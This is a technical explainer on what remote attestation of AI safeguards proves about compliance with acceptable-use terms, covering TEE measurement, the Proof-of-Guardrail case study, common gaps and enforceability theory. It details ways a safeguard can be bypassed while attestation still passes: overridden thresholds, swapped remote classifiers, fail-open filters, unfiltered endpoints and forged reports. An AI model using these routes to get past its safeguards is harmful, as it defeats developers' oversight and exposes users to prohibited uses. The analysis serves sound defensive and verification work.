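# What attested safeguards can and cannot show about compliance with acceptable-use terms for AI models

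## What attestation proves and what an acceptable-use policy asks for

In remote attestation, a computer's hardware signs a statement of which software the machine loaded, so that a distant party can check it. A bank can use this to refuse connections from machines in an unknown state. An acceptable-use policy sets rules for what people may do with a product, in this case an AI model. A company that lets another party run its model wants to know whether that party is following the rules. Attestation gives the company firm knowledge only of which files the other party's machine loaded.

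The example throughout is a developer that licenses the weights of a language model (the numbers produced by training, which anyone who can read them can copy) to an operator, which runs the model on its own servers and offers it to users. The licence forbids using the model to write fraudulent messages. To support this ban, the developer supplies a safeguard, a classifier that scores each request and each output between 0 and 1 and blocks any that score 0.8 or more. The weights arrive encrypted, and the operator must run them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The developer releases the decryption key only if the attestation matches what it expects.

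Most of this already exists as a product design. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture in which model companies deliver encrypted weights to hardware that the customer controls. The customer keeps its data, the model company keeps its weights, and the model company does not see the inputs or outputs. That privacy is a selling point, but it is also why the model company has to rely so heavily on attestation.

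### From launch to key release

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a sequence that starts before the operator switches anything on. The developer builds and signs a guest image, a complete virtual machine with its operating system and model-serving software. The developer also encrypts the weights and writes down the conditions for releasing the key. Someone also has to compute the reference value, which is the hash that the checking party will expect. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that, in practice, changes whenever the data does.

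The operator then launches the image, and the hardware measures it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how this goes on AMD's server chips. A small separate processor on the chip builds up a hash as the virtual machine loads, one page of memory at a time:

$$D_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}(D_i,\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{contents}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

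Here $D_i$ is the running hash before page $i$, and SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each step takes in the result of the step before, the final number, called the measurement, depends on the whole sequence. Changing one byte of an ordinary page, or loading the same pages in a different order, produces a different measurement.

Next, the checking party sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The virtual machine requests an attestation report from the small processor and supplies 64 bytes of arbitrary data, which can contain the nonce or the hash of an encryption key. The processor signs the measurement, those 64 bytes and a description of the platform, using a key that it derives from secrets fused into the chip. AMD's certificates authenticate that key.

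The checking party verifies the certificates and the signature, but as Asad and colleagues point out, a valid signature only establishes that genuine AMD hardware produced the report. The checking party must also confirm that the measurement equals the reference value, debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough, and the nonce is the one it just sent. NVIDIA's flow also collects evidence from the graphics processor and binds it to the same nonce. If everything matches, a key service sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel, and the model becomes readable inside protected memory. If anything fails to match, NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* specifies that the system must fail closed, which leaves the operator with an encrypted file.

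*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that produces evidence, the verifier compares that evidence with reference values, and the relying party acts on the result. In one of the document's use cases, which is very close to the licensing example, a manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, after the customer's device passes attestation. In the licensing example, the attester is the operator's virtual machine, the verifier is a service that the developer runs or chooses, and the relying party is the key service acting for the developer.

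The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. In the "passport" model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier first and then presents the result to the relying party. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial AI service that uses both models, depending on whether the chip comes from AMD or Intel. The customer is the relying party, and its software checks Cohere's deployment before sending any data. The mechanism is the same as in the licensing example, but here it protects the customer.

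The weak point of attestation is the reference value, the expected hash. To connect that hash with code a person can read, someone must be able to rebuild the image byte for byte, and a single different timestamp in a file changes the hash. Cohere addresses this by publishing its expected measurements in signed releases and making the source code open. Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and the supplier of the reference values decides what counts as good.

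### Launch-time and runtime measurement

The measurement described above covers the virtual machine's launch. According to Asad and colleagues, it typically includes the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's startup files and command line, and the processor's initial state. It leaves out whatever loads later, including disks, downloaded code and changes in memory. It may therefore miss a safeguard such as a classifier, which is a large file and will often be stored on a disk.

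*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) sorts attestation into four levels: hardware, firmware, kernel, and all software above the kernel. Basic deployments focus on hardware and firmware, and give assurance only about the initial launch state. Safeguards run above the kernel, so a buyer who hears that a deployment "has attestation" can't tell from that whether the attestation covers the safeguard.

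Engineers can extend what attestation covers. A measured kernel can hold the hash of a disk's contents and check each block as it reads it, so that the launch measurement covers the disk indirectly. Alternatively, software can keep a running record. The Linux kernel (2025) documentation for TDX, Intel's counterpart to AMD's system, lists one register for the initial contents and four that software can extend at run time. Extending a register means hashing its old value together with the new entry, so software can add to the record but can't remove an entry without detection. If trusted code records the classifier's hash just before loading the classifier, the verifier can see that hash too.

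TDX also has fields for configuration identifiers, which could hold the hash of a settings file. The hardware only stores the identifier, so a measured program inside the virtual machine has to compare it with the settings in use.

Even runtime measurement only records what was loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug in the model-serving software to change the threshold in memory from 0.8 to 0.99, the measurement registers stay the same. Repeating the attestation doesn't reveal the change either. A fresh nonce shows that the machine produced the response recently, but the launch measurement in that response still dates from when the machine started.

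### The primer's list

Asad and colleagues set out the limits of an AMD attestation report in two lists. The report proves that:

- genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP generated it;
- the hardware has a specific version of firmware and microcode;
- the virtual machine launched with a specific measured set of bytes;
- the virtual machine supplied specific data of its own with the request, such as a nonce;
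- a specific party authorised the launch, if the owner used an optional signed block for that purpose.

It does not prove that:

- the code is correct or secure;
- the virtual machine has stayed free of compromise since launch;
- the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, behaves correctly outside the protected boundary;
- side channels such as timing leak no information;
- the code does what its vendor claims.

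They sum up the measurement as "identity, not behavior". An image with a backdoor still has a valid measurement, which the hardware will sign.

What attestation proves depends on certain conditions, and one of them fits licensing badly. AMD's design assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine will not mount invasive attacks on it. In a public cloud, the host is a large company with little interest in a particular tenant's secrets, but in the licensing example it is the operator, whose compliance is in question. Researchers have demonstrated practical attacks through the memory bus. Others used software alone to extract the secret behind the signing key from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which is enough to forge reports on those chips, though a patch has since closed the initial way in. A developer with a hostile licensee should take these attacks seriously, but a harder problem remains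 even if the hardware resists them.

### What the policy asks for

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, describe acceptable-use policies as rules on how people may or may not use a model. They looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found an explicit licence for 425 but an acceptable-use policy for only 106. They argue that a policy generally doesn't bind anyone until binding licence terms incorporate it. Users may never have agreed to it or even seen it, and a permissive open-source licence may contradict it. Developers who release their weights often have no practical way to detect how others use them.

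A signed licence between developer and operator deals with consent and notice. It does nothing about detection, and the TEE makes detection harder still.

A developer can monitor how a model is used on its own service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for this, with warnings, throttling and suspension for suspected violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that look for specific types of violation, working alongside human reviewers. In NVIDIA's design, the logs must cover attestation and key release without recording prompts or responses, so the developer can learn from them when a machine qualified for a key but not what anyone asked the model. The safeguard inside the TEE therefore has to work without the developer's reviewers.

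*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such safeguard, which Anthropic built against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange between user and model. It passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute and decides whether to refuse. The researchers set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They chose that figure based on how much general traffic they were willing to flag. They tested resistance to attack separately, and they state that no defence is perfectly robust.

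Some classifiers learn what to block during training, while others read the rule as text each time they run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model of the second type, which lets developers supply any policy without retraining. The policy rule, the written instruction that defines what is prohibited, is then a separate input from the classifier's weights. An attestation that covers only the weights therefore can't show which policy the classifier was given, or even whether the policy was blank.

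### What a threshold of 0.8 shows

If the measurement covers the settings file on the operator's machine, attestation can show that the threshold was 0.8, but not that this threshold blocks the prohibited use.

Write $s(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to a request $x$. The safeguard blocks $x$ when $s(x) \geq 0.8$. The measurement pins down the scoring function and the number 0.8. What the developer cares about is the miss rate, the share of prohibited requests that the safeguard lets through:

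$$\text{miss rate} = P\big(s(x) < 0.8 \mid x \text{ is prohibited}\big)$$

How well a classifier enforces an acceptable-use policy depends on which prohibited requests people send and how the classifier scores them. You can't determine either from a hash. Two classifiers with a threshold of 0.8 could both pass attestation even if one misses 2% of requests for fraudulent messages and the other misses 60%. The same classifier could also do well in English and badly in another language, with the same measurement in both cases.

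Real classifiers make mistakes. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gives the larger version F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two moderation benchmarks. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that deserved it, and recall $R$, the share of prohibited items that the classifier caught, which is one minus the miss rate. It is calculated as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, so a classifier that made no errors would score 100%. Loading the right file does not make the classifier more accurate.

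NVIDIA's description of attestation as the point where "the business agreement becomes enforceable" is only partly right. If a clause says the operator may run only the approved image on approved hardware, attestation enforces it rather well, because an operator who breaks it never gets the key. For a clause against fraudulent messages, key release puts the agreed safeguard in place, but it happens before any user has typed anything, so it cannot show whether later messages are fraudulent.

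### From "attested" to "enforced"

For "attested" to mean "enforced", six claims must all hold.

1. *The machine loaded the right files.* This is what a measurement is for, and it supports the claim directly, so long as it reaches the classifier and the policy rule as well as the firmware and kernel.

2. *Every request passes through them.* A measurement gives partial support. It can show that the software which routes requests is a known version, and the encryption stops the operator from simply copying the weights to a machine with no safeguard. But somebody has to have read that software and found no path around the classifier. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties usually don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code, though high-assurance deployments may call for it. The developer knows its own image. An outsider who sees only the hash is in a much weaker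 position.

3. *The settings are the agreed ones.* A measurement supports this if it covers the settings and if nothing can change them afterwards. A threshold inside the measured image qualifies. One that an administrator can adjust from a control panel does not.

4. *The classifier decides correctly.* A measurement gives no support here. The evidence has to come from testing, and the most a measurement can do is confirm that the file on the machine is the file that somebody tested. Property-based attestation is an attempt to make that link formal.

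5. *Its rule matches the term.* The licence forbids "fraudulent messages", while the policy rule might tell the classifier to look for requests that mention stolen card numbers. A measurement can establish which rule was in place. Whether that rule captures what the licence means is a question of reading and judgement, and a classifier that applies the wrong rule flawlessly still fails to enforce the term.

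6. *The forbidden conduct is visible in the requests or outputs.* A user asks for a polite letter telling customers to confirm their account details by Friday. If the user works for the bank, the letter is routine, and if not, it may be the start of a fraud. The text can be identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only the text has nothing to go on, however good it is. A measurement of the classifier can't supply the missing fact. Acceptable-use terms differ a great deal in how often they run into this, depending on whether they forbid a kind of text or something a person later does with it.

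## Reading a safeguard attestation: what was measured and what was left out

An attestation report consists of hashes, version numbers and flags, with no field labeled "safeguard". To find out whether the report covers a safeguard, a reader can list everything that can change whether the system blocks a request, then look for each item in the report.

### Listing what affects a decision

When a request arrives in the licensing example, routing code determines whether the classifier sees it at all. The classifier's weights turn the request into a score, perhaps with the help of a written policy. More code compares the score with the threshold and acts on the result. That gives a minimum list:

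- the classifier's weights;
- the file or setting that holds the threshold, and the action that follows when a score reaches it;
- the policy text, if the classifier reads one;
- the routing code, including what it does when the classifier fails to answer;
- any remote service that the safeguard calls;
- the update channel, meaning whatever lets someone replace any of these.

The operating system and firmware belong on the list too, since they can interfere with everything above them.

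Each item then gets one of three marks. It is *measured* if its bytes went into a hash in the report and the reader has a reference value for that hash. It is *fixed by measured code* if the report has no hash for it, but measured code holds the expected hash and rejects anything else. It is *open to change* if somebody could alter it and the attestation would still pass. In doubtful cases, the reader can ask who could change the item and which number in the report would then differ. If no number would differ, the item is open to change.

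The same register can hold different measurements on different platforms. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, PCR8 (platform configuration register 8) on AMD machines holds a hash of the deployment's configuration data. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR8 on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves holds a hash of the certificate that signed the software image, which does not show the deployment's settings. A summary screen cannot replace checking the register values. Cohere's customers see a green shield in an app, but Cohere warns them not to rely on it because nothing ties the display to their own connection.

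The word "policy" can also mislead, because in attestation documents it usually means the rules for accepting a machine or the list of programs the machine may run, not the acceptable-use terms. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that Trustee, an open-source verifier, exposes only a hash of that list. They built a component that reads out the permitted software images, commands and debug settings, which is the form a reader needs for the inventory.

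A setting can appear in the evidence without being in force. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a research system that runs AI agents inside a TEE so that regulators can check what the agents did. For each prompt, KNOX determines which operating-system functions the agent may use and installs filters to block the rest. The list of permitted functions goes into the signed evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that the hardware's report alone cannot confirm that the filters were installed. They suggest recording the filters in a runtime register, but leave that for future work.

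### A full example: Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a safeguard attestation, with public code. "Guardrail" is the paper's word for a safeguard. The operator runs an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan steps and call tools, and offers it to the public as a chat bot. The operator wants to prove to users that an open-source guardrail checks the bot, without showing them the operator's private prompts.

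*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a project page from Sahara AI, where most of the team works, illustrates the problem of false advertising with an invented example. A company advertises its finance assistant's answers as fact-checked, but it has switched off the fact-checker and instructed the assistant to promote the company's own shares, and users can't tell.

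The design splits the software into a public wrapper program and a private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its configuration, and everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls, passes through it. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper first. The operator then loads the agent, which the measurement does not cover.

When a user sends an input $x$, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response $r$. It then computes

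$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

and requests an attestation containing both $d$ and the wrapper's measurement $m$. The user receives the response with the signed document and checks that the signature leads back to the TEE's maker, that $m$ equals the expected hash of the published wrapper, and that hashing the input and response gives $d$. If all three checks pass, the published wrapper produced that response to that input. This goes further than a single check at key release, because every input gets a new attestation.

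The team built the system around OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The only language model endpoint OpenClaw can reach is a small local server inside the enclave, Amazon's term for the protected area. This server intercepts every call and applies the guardrail, while the actual model, GPT-5.1, runs elsewhere. The team tried two guardrails. One was the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. The other was Loki, which picks out factual claims and checks them by searching the web.

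This setting suits attestation better than the licensing example in one respect, because the operator rents the machine and has no physical access to it. But everyone has to trust Amazon completely. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) points out that Amazon owns both the signing key and the infrastructure.

### The tests and the price

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 runs, and the measurement failed to match each time. They changed a random byte of the attestation document 100 times and altered the response 100 times, and the user's check detected every change.

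These tests show that the team connected the parts correctly. A perfect score was expected, since a hash that missed a changed byte would be broken. None of the three attacks involves trying to get unsafe content past a guardrail that is running as published.

Running inside the enclave made each step about 25% to 38% slower. A Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds on average, compared with 421 outside it, and a Loki check took 20.4 seconds, compared with 16.0. Times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. Generating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5.

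The enclave machine cost \$0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server (\$0.0104) that could otherwise run the agent. It cost more mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. Over a 30-day month, the enclave machine would cost about \$138 and the ordinary server about \$7.50, a difference few companies would notice.

### What the valid proof left open

In the experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items from ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from people's queries to a chatbot. Its precision was 0.59, so about four in ten of the items it flagged were safe. It also flagged 11% of the safe items. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual responses but wrongly flagged 39% of the factual ones. The paper is about proving that a guardrail ran and does not try to improve these figures. The unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 missed would still have passed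 with a valid proof attached.

The enclave measured the code that contacts the Llama Guard classifier, but no model weights. The wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models on other companies' servers, and the experiments used outside services for every model call. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can check the remote server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the genuine service. Users must decide for themselves whether to trust that service. The certificate identifies the server and not the model it runs, so the host could switch to an older or smaller version of the classifier without changing $m$.

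Researchers who test guardrails face the same limit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many refusals the guardrail itself causes. The researchers ran two text-only guardrails themselves, so they could establish that images never reached the classifier, rather than reaching it and having no effect. They make no such claim about a third party's guardrail that the deployer cannot inspect.

Keeping the classifier outside the attested environment also helps explain the low overhead. At the usual two bytes per parameter, eight billion parameters take up about 16 GB, which is all the memory on the team's machine. KNOX shows that a classifier can run inside on larger hardware. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's action complies with a regulation, and the evidence includes a hash of the judge's weights, which establishes which judge was used. Duddu and colleagues state that they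 tested the judge's accuracy but did not prove it.

The private agent is designed so that the operator can change it. If it could run commands inside the enclave, it might be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting anything the operator loads later to non-executable prompts. *ClawGuard*, Jin's account of the prototype, makes the guarantee conditional on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave" and lists stronger execution constraints as future work. A hostile operator could also find and exploit weaknesses in the public guardrail while every reply still carried a valid proof.

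The demonstration has two further gaps that would be easy to close. One is that, in the version behind the team's Telegram bot, the hash covers the response but not the input. The proof therefore shows that the guarded bot produced certain words, but not what it was answering, so a reply such as "Yes, that sounds sensible" could come from another conversation.

The other gap is in the user's check. Sahara AI tells users to compare one register, PCR2. Trail of Bits works out what the first three registers cover, which in simplified form is:

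$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PCR0} &= H(\text{kernel, boot command line, all file bundles})\\
\text{PCR1} &= H(\text{kernel, boot command line, first file bundle})\\
\text{PCR2} &= H(\text{remaining file bundles})
\end{aligned}$$

The first bundle holds the programs that start the machine, and the rest hold the application, including the guardrail. Someone could replace the kernel underneath the guardrail without changing PCR2. Trail of Bits recommends checking all three registers. Sahara AI's sample document already includes PCR0, so comparing that value too would be most of the fix.

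The inventory for the demonstration comes out like this:

| Component | Where it is | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Routing code and guardrail settings | Inside the enclave image | Measured |
| Kernel and start-up programs | Inside the image, outside PCR2 | Measured, but only if the user also checks PCR0 or PCR1 |
| Choice of remote services | Written into the wrapper | Fixed by measured code, if the wrapper checks certificates |
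| Llama Guard 3's weights | On another company's server | Open to change |
| The model that writes the replies | On another company's server | Open to change |
| The operator's agent and prompts | Loaded after measurement | Open to change, by design |
| Updates to the wrapper | A new image with a new hash | Measured |

Jin and colleagues do not oversell the result. They write that the proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

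### What community-agreed guardrails would take

One proposed remedy is for users to insist on proofs for "best-practice" guardrails and wrappers. A community would decide which ones qualify through research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break them. Casual users won't evaluate guardrails themselves, so they would rely on the community's judgement. The idea is sensible, but it involves much more than agreeing on a classifier.

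No guardrail is best practice for every kind of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports two tests of the same Llama Guard 3 model. The model flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with planted text, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. An approval would therefore have to name the kind of violation it applies to, and approval for a fraud clause would need evidence about fraud.

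The community would also have to approve complete builds, because "Llama Guard 3" names only a model and the inventory shows how much else affects a decision. An approval that a user can check against an attestation would have to list the wrapper, the settings and the classifier's weights, with the hash of each.

Outsiders also need to be able to reproduce those hashes. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to test a Google DeepMind model on prompts that Google could not see. *Double Blind Evals*, their paper, points out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. An exact rebuild can be hard, though. In 2024, Trail of Bits compared three copies each of Amazon's start-up program and enclave driver: one from a rented machine, one from Amazon's code repository and one that Trail of Bits built from source. All three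 copies of each file had different hashes. Both files are in the part of the image that PCR2 does not measure.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the list of approved hashes and withdraw approval when a guardrail proves weak. Cohere does this for its own service through signed releases, but that means the supplier is approving its own guardrails. The closest thing to a neutral body in these sources is the ROOST Model Community, which OpenAI helped to launch alongside gpt-oss-safeguard. Its members share practices and evaluation results for open safety models, but they do not yet issue such a list.

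A developer licensing its weights to one operator doesn't have to wait for the community's judgement, because it can choose the guardrail, build the image and record the hashes itself. Members of the public, who have no contract with the operator, do need that judgement.

### Common omissions and how to find them

Jin and colleagues published enough for an outsider to find the gaps. When an operator discloses less, the reader has to know where to look, and the same few omissions are likely to recur.

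A hash of a safeguard's weights does not cover a policy given to the classifier as a prompt, as with gpt-oss-safeguard. A traditional moderation classifier infers its rule from thousands of labelled examples, so a hash of its weights identifies the rule, even if nobody can read the rule from the weights. A prompted policy can change at any time. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies with its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard and adjusts them later. Each adjustment changes what the safeguard blocks but not the hash of the weights.

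A reader can detect this by finding the code that assembles the classifier's input and checking where the policy text comes from. The attestation covers the text if it comes from a file in the measured image, but the text can be changed if it comes from a database, an administrator's control panel or the request itself. KNOX addresses this by binding the applicable regulations into its signed evidence.

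A verifier can miss a changed threshold in the same way. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists what a verifier receives from Confidential Space, Google's service for running packaged applications in a TEE. The token contains a hash of the application image and, in separate fields, the start-up command and the environment variables, which are named settings passed to a program when it starts. Suppose the image contains a threshold of 0.8 but lets an environment variable replace it, and the operator starts it with 0.99. The image's hash is still correct. The 0.99 appears in the token, but a verifier that compares only the hash will accept the machine.

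The image's author can prevent this. According to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*, a label in the image lists the variables that the operator may set, and the operator cannot replace the start-up command unless the author allows it. The label is part of the image, so the image's hash covers it. These restrictions don't help if the program downloads its threshold from a server after it starts. The token then doesn't include the threshold, and the only sign of the download is the instruction in the source code.

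What the system does when content crosses the threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. Microsoft's documentation for the content filter on its Azure cloud describes an "annotate only" setting for approved customers, in which the classifier labels content but the system blocks nothing. Proof that the classifier ran would still be valid in this mode.

The conditions for accepting a machine can leave a channel for updates. AWS recommends using PCR8, the signing certificate, for flexibility, because a rule based on it keeps working when the image changes. This makes maintenance easier, but it also lets whoever holds the signing key swap the classifier and still satisfy the rule. Google's tokens offer a similar choice between an image's hash and its signature. A licence that names a particular safeguard needs the hash. Remote login is a cruder update channel. Trask and colleagues warn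 that if it is left running, an administrator can change the code after the enclave has issued its signed hash. The reader should check that the image has no remote-login service, or at least no way to reach it.

A second endpoint without the classifier is harder to spot, because everything on the first endpoint looks right. Microsoft's filter does not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, so a developer who adds a voice feature may unintentionally add an unfiltered path. A reviewer can find such paths by listing every address at which the software accepts requests and every format it accepts, then following each one through the routing code to see whether it reaches the classifier.

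That search covers only the machine in the report. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the operator can also run another copy of the bot without the guardrail, since anyone with an account can call the underlying model. A reply without a proof could have come from any machine. The licensing example is stronger here because the operator can't decrypt the weights on a second machine.

The last omission is a classifier that fails open, letting requests through when it is unavailable. Microsoft documents that when its own filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, with an ordinary success code and an error message in one field of the response. An application that ignores that field will show the user unfiltered text. One reason to build a service this way is that many customers would rather lose the filter for a minute than lose the product. But an attestation would look the same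 during the outage as before it, because the measured code is working as designed. KNOX does the opposite. If it cannot produce the evidence for an action, it does not carry out the action and records a stop. To find out which kind of system they have, readers can check what the routing code does after a timeout, or ask the operator to switch off the classifier in a test deployment and send a request that the classifier should block.

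## Sorting acceptable-use terms by what the system can observe

Suppose the inventory shows that the attestation covers the classifier, its policy text, its threshold and the routing code. The developer still needs to know which acceptable-use terms this safeguard could enforce even if the classifier never made a mistake. Computer scientists studied this question long before today's language models, first for operating systems and later for medical records, and most of their findings apply to these models too.

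### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program one step at a time and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so does a safeguard that blocks requests. One example in the paper is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this rule, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it tries to send a message.

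Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only rules that meet three conditions. Whether a program's run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on what else the program might have done. A breach must count even if a later step could put it right, since that step may never come. And every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps.

If a rule requires a seller to deliver whatever a customer has paid for, a monitor can block the seller's software from doing anything else until it delivers, but the software can do nothing. The monitor can never identify a moment of breach, because the software might still deliver later.

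Adding a deadline creates a definite moment of breach, but the monitor still can't prevent the breach. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate events that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because that breach happens when time runs out and the monitor can't stop the clock.

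Anthropic's terms require dangerous equipment that acts on its models' output to stop, or hold a safe state, if the connection to Anthropic's service drops. Software on the model's server can't trigger this over a connection that has failed, so the equipment's own controller has to do it.

Schneider points out that a ban on sending only works if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending, and some of those may be hard to find. An endpoint that bypasses a safeguard's classifier is one such gap. Schneider also notes that a monitor can enforce a rule it cannot enforce directly by enforcing a stricter one that it can, but it will then also stop things that the original rule allowed. In the extreme case, it prevents every violation by blocking everything.

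### Obligations after the handover

A safeguard processes requests and outputs, but many acceptable-use terms concern what people do with an output once they have it. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) addresses the same problem for personal data, where one party gives data to another and wants to control what happens next, for example by requiring the recipient to delete the data after 30 days or use it only for research.

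*On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) sorts a data recipient's obligations by what the data provider can do about them. The provider can control some obligations, meaning that a mechanism on the recipient's side makes a breach impossible. The paper's list of mechanisms already included trusted hardware. The provider can only observe other obligations, through audits, trusted logs or watermarks that identify the source of a leaked copy. The paper compares these to red traffic lights, which the police can't stop drivers from running, although a camera lets them fine those who do. If the provider can neither control nor observe an obligation, it can only get a promise. The paper gives "do not re-distribute data" as a case where nobody may be able to see what the recipient does.

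Pretschner and colleagues turn this into a procedure for going through a policy:

1. Pick out the obligations that an available mechanism can control.
2. Divide the remainder into those that somebody can observe and those that nobody can.
3. Weaken as many of the unobservable ones as possible until there is something to observe.
4. Give each observable obligation a way to detect a breach and a consequence for it.

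The only condition on weakening a term is that any breach of the weaker version must also be a breach of the original. For example, it is hard to see whether a recipient has deleted some data, but a log might show whether it ran the delete command. If it never ran the command, it broke its promise to delete the data. A check of this kind can't establish compliance, though, because a recipient that ran the command could still have a copy on a backup drive.

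They also note that control depends on which mechanisms are available. A term that relies on a promise today may become checkable once someone builds the right tool.

### Why a log does not reveal a purpose

Many acceptable-use terms prohibit a purpose, such as surveillance or fraud. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing asked when an auditor can determine the purpose of actions from a record of them. In their main example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The rules let him send a patient's record there for treatment, but not to make money.

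The auditor models the physician's choices. In the model, the X-ray is clear enough for a diagnosis nine times out of ten. Otherwise, the physician has to send the record to the practice, which finds the answer in 80% of cases. The auditor then works out what someone who cared only about treatment would do and compares that with the log.

If the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the physician sent the record anyway, he broke the rule, because the referral only delayed the diagnosis. If the X-ray was unclear, the audit is inconclusive, because sending the record was right for treatment but a physician who wanted the fee would also have sent it. Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove compliance with such a rule, because in any realistic case some other purpose would fit the same actions.

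Whether an auditor can prove compliance or a breach depends on how the rule is written. Under a rule that allows access *only for* treatment, the auditor can sometimes prove a breach but can't prove compliance. Under a rule that says *not for* profit, the auditor can clear a physician whose actions would make no sense for somebody seeking profit, but can't prove a breach if the actions would make sense. Acceptable-use policies consist largely of "not for" rules, so even with a complete log, an auditor can clear some users but will seldom prove that anyone broke the rule.

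A safeguard has much less information than this auditor, who knows what the X-ray showed and how the hospital works. A language model can also write a fraudulent letter that reads just like a bank's, and the letter does its harm after it is sent, when the log has already ended. Language models therefore don't offer the reassurance that Tschantz and colleagues find, to some extent, in the case of a physician who has bad motives but is at least doing the right things.

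### Four classes of term

These results suggest sorting acceptable-use terms by where to find the fact that determines compliance. That fact may be in the machine, in the text, somewhere else in the world when the request arrives, or in what a person intends or does later.

*System facts* are properties of the software and hardware, such as which model version is running, whether a particular safeguard is loaded and whether a rate limit exists. Attestation can check these directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for treaties, arguing that inspectors should be able to verify a rule if its drafters can express it in measurable properties of models, data and code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists the claim that safeguards against certain uses "have been in place" among those that hardware could help verify.

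Some rules about behaviour also belong here because software can apply them exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives the example of an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules. It must not let transfers to any one recipient exceed a daily cap, it must send nothing after the user revokes access, and it must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the first two rules requires only adding up transfers and comparing the order of events, so correct code with a reliable clock will never misjudge either. A developer who has read the code and verified its hash has most of the evidence it needs for these two rules. The third rule requires a judgment about what counts as personal information, and whatever makes that judgment will make mistakes.

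Attestation can show that the software limits each account to 100 requests an hour, but it can't rule out one person having ten accounts.

*Visible content* covers terms that a competent reader could apply by looking only at the request or the output, such as a ban on explicit stories. A classifier can check these terms with a measurable error rate, and it works best when one exchange contains the whole violation. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, current runtime monitors for AI agents offer guarantees for only a single step or a short run of steps, and no current system reliably bridges the gap between safe actions and safe tasks at scale. A user who splits a prohibited job into twenty harmless-looking requests exploits that gap.

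*Outside facts*, such as consent, authorisation, identity and location, are already true or false when the request arrives. Somebody could often prove them with a signed form or an entry in a register, but the classifier doesn't have that evidence. The user can type "I have permission" whether or not it is true.

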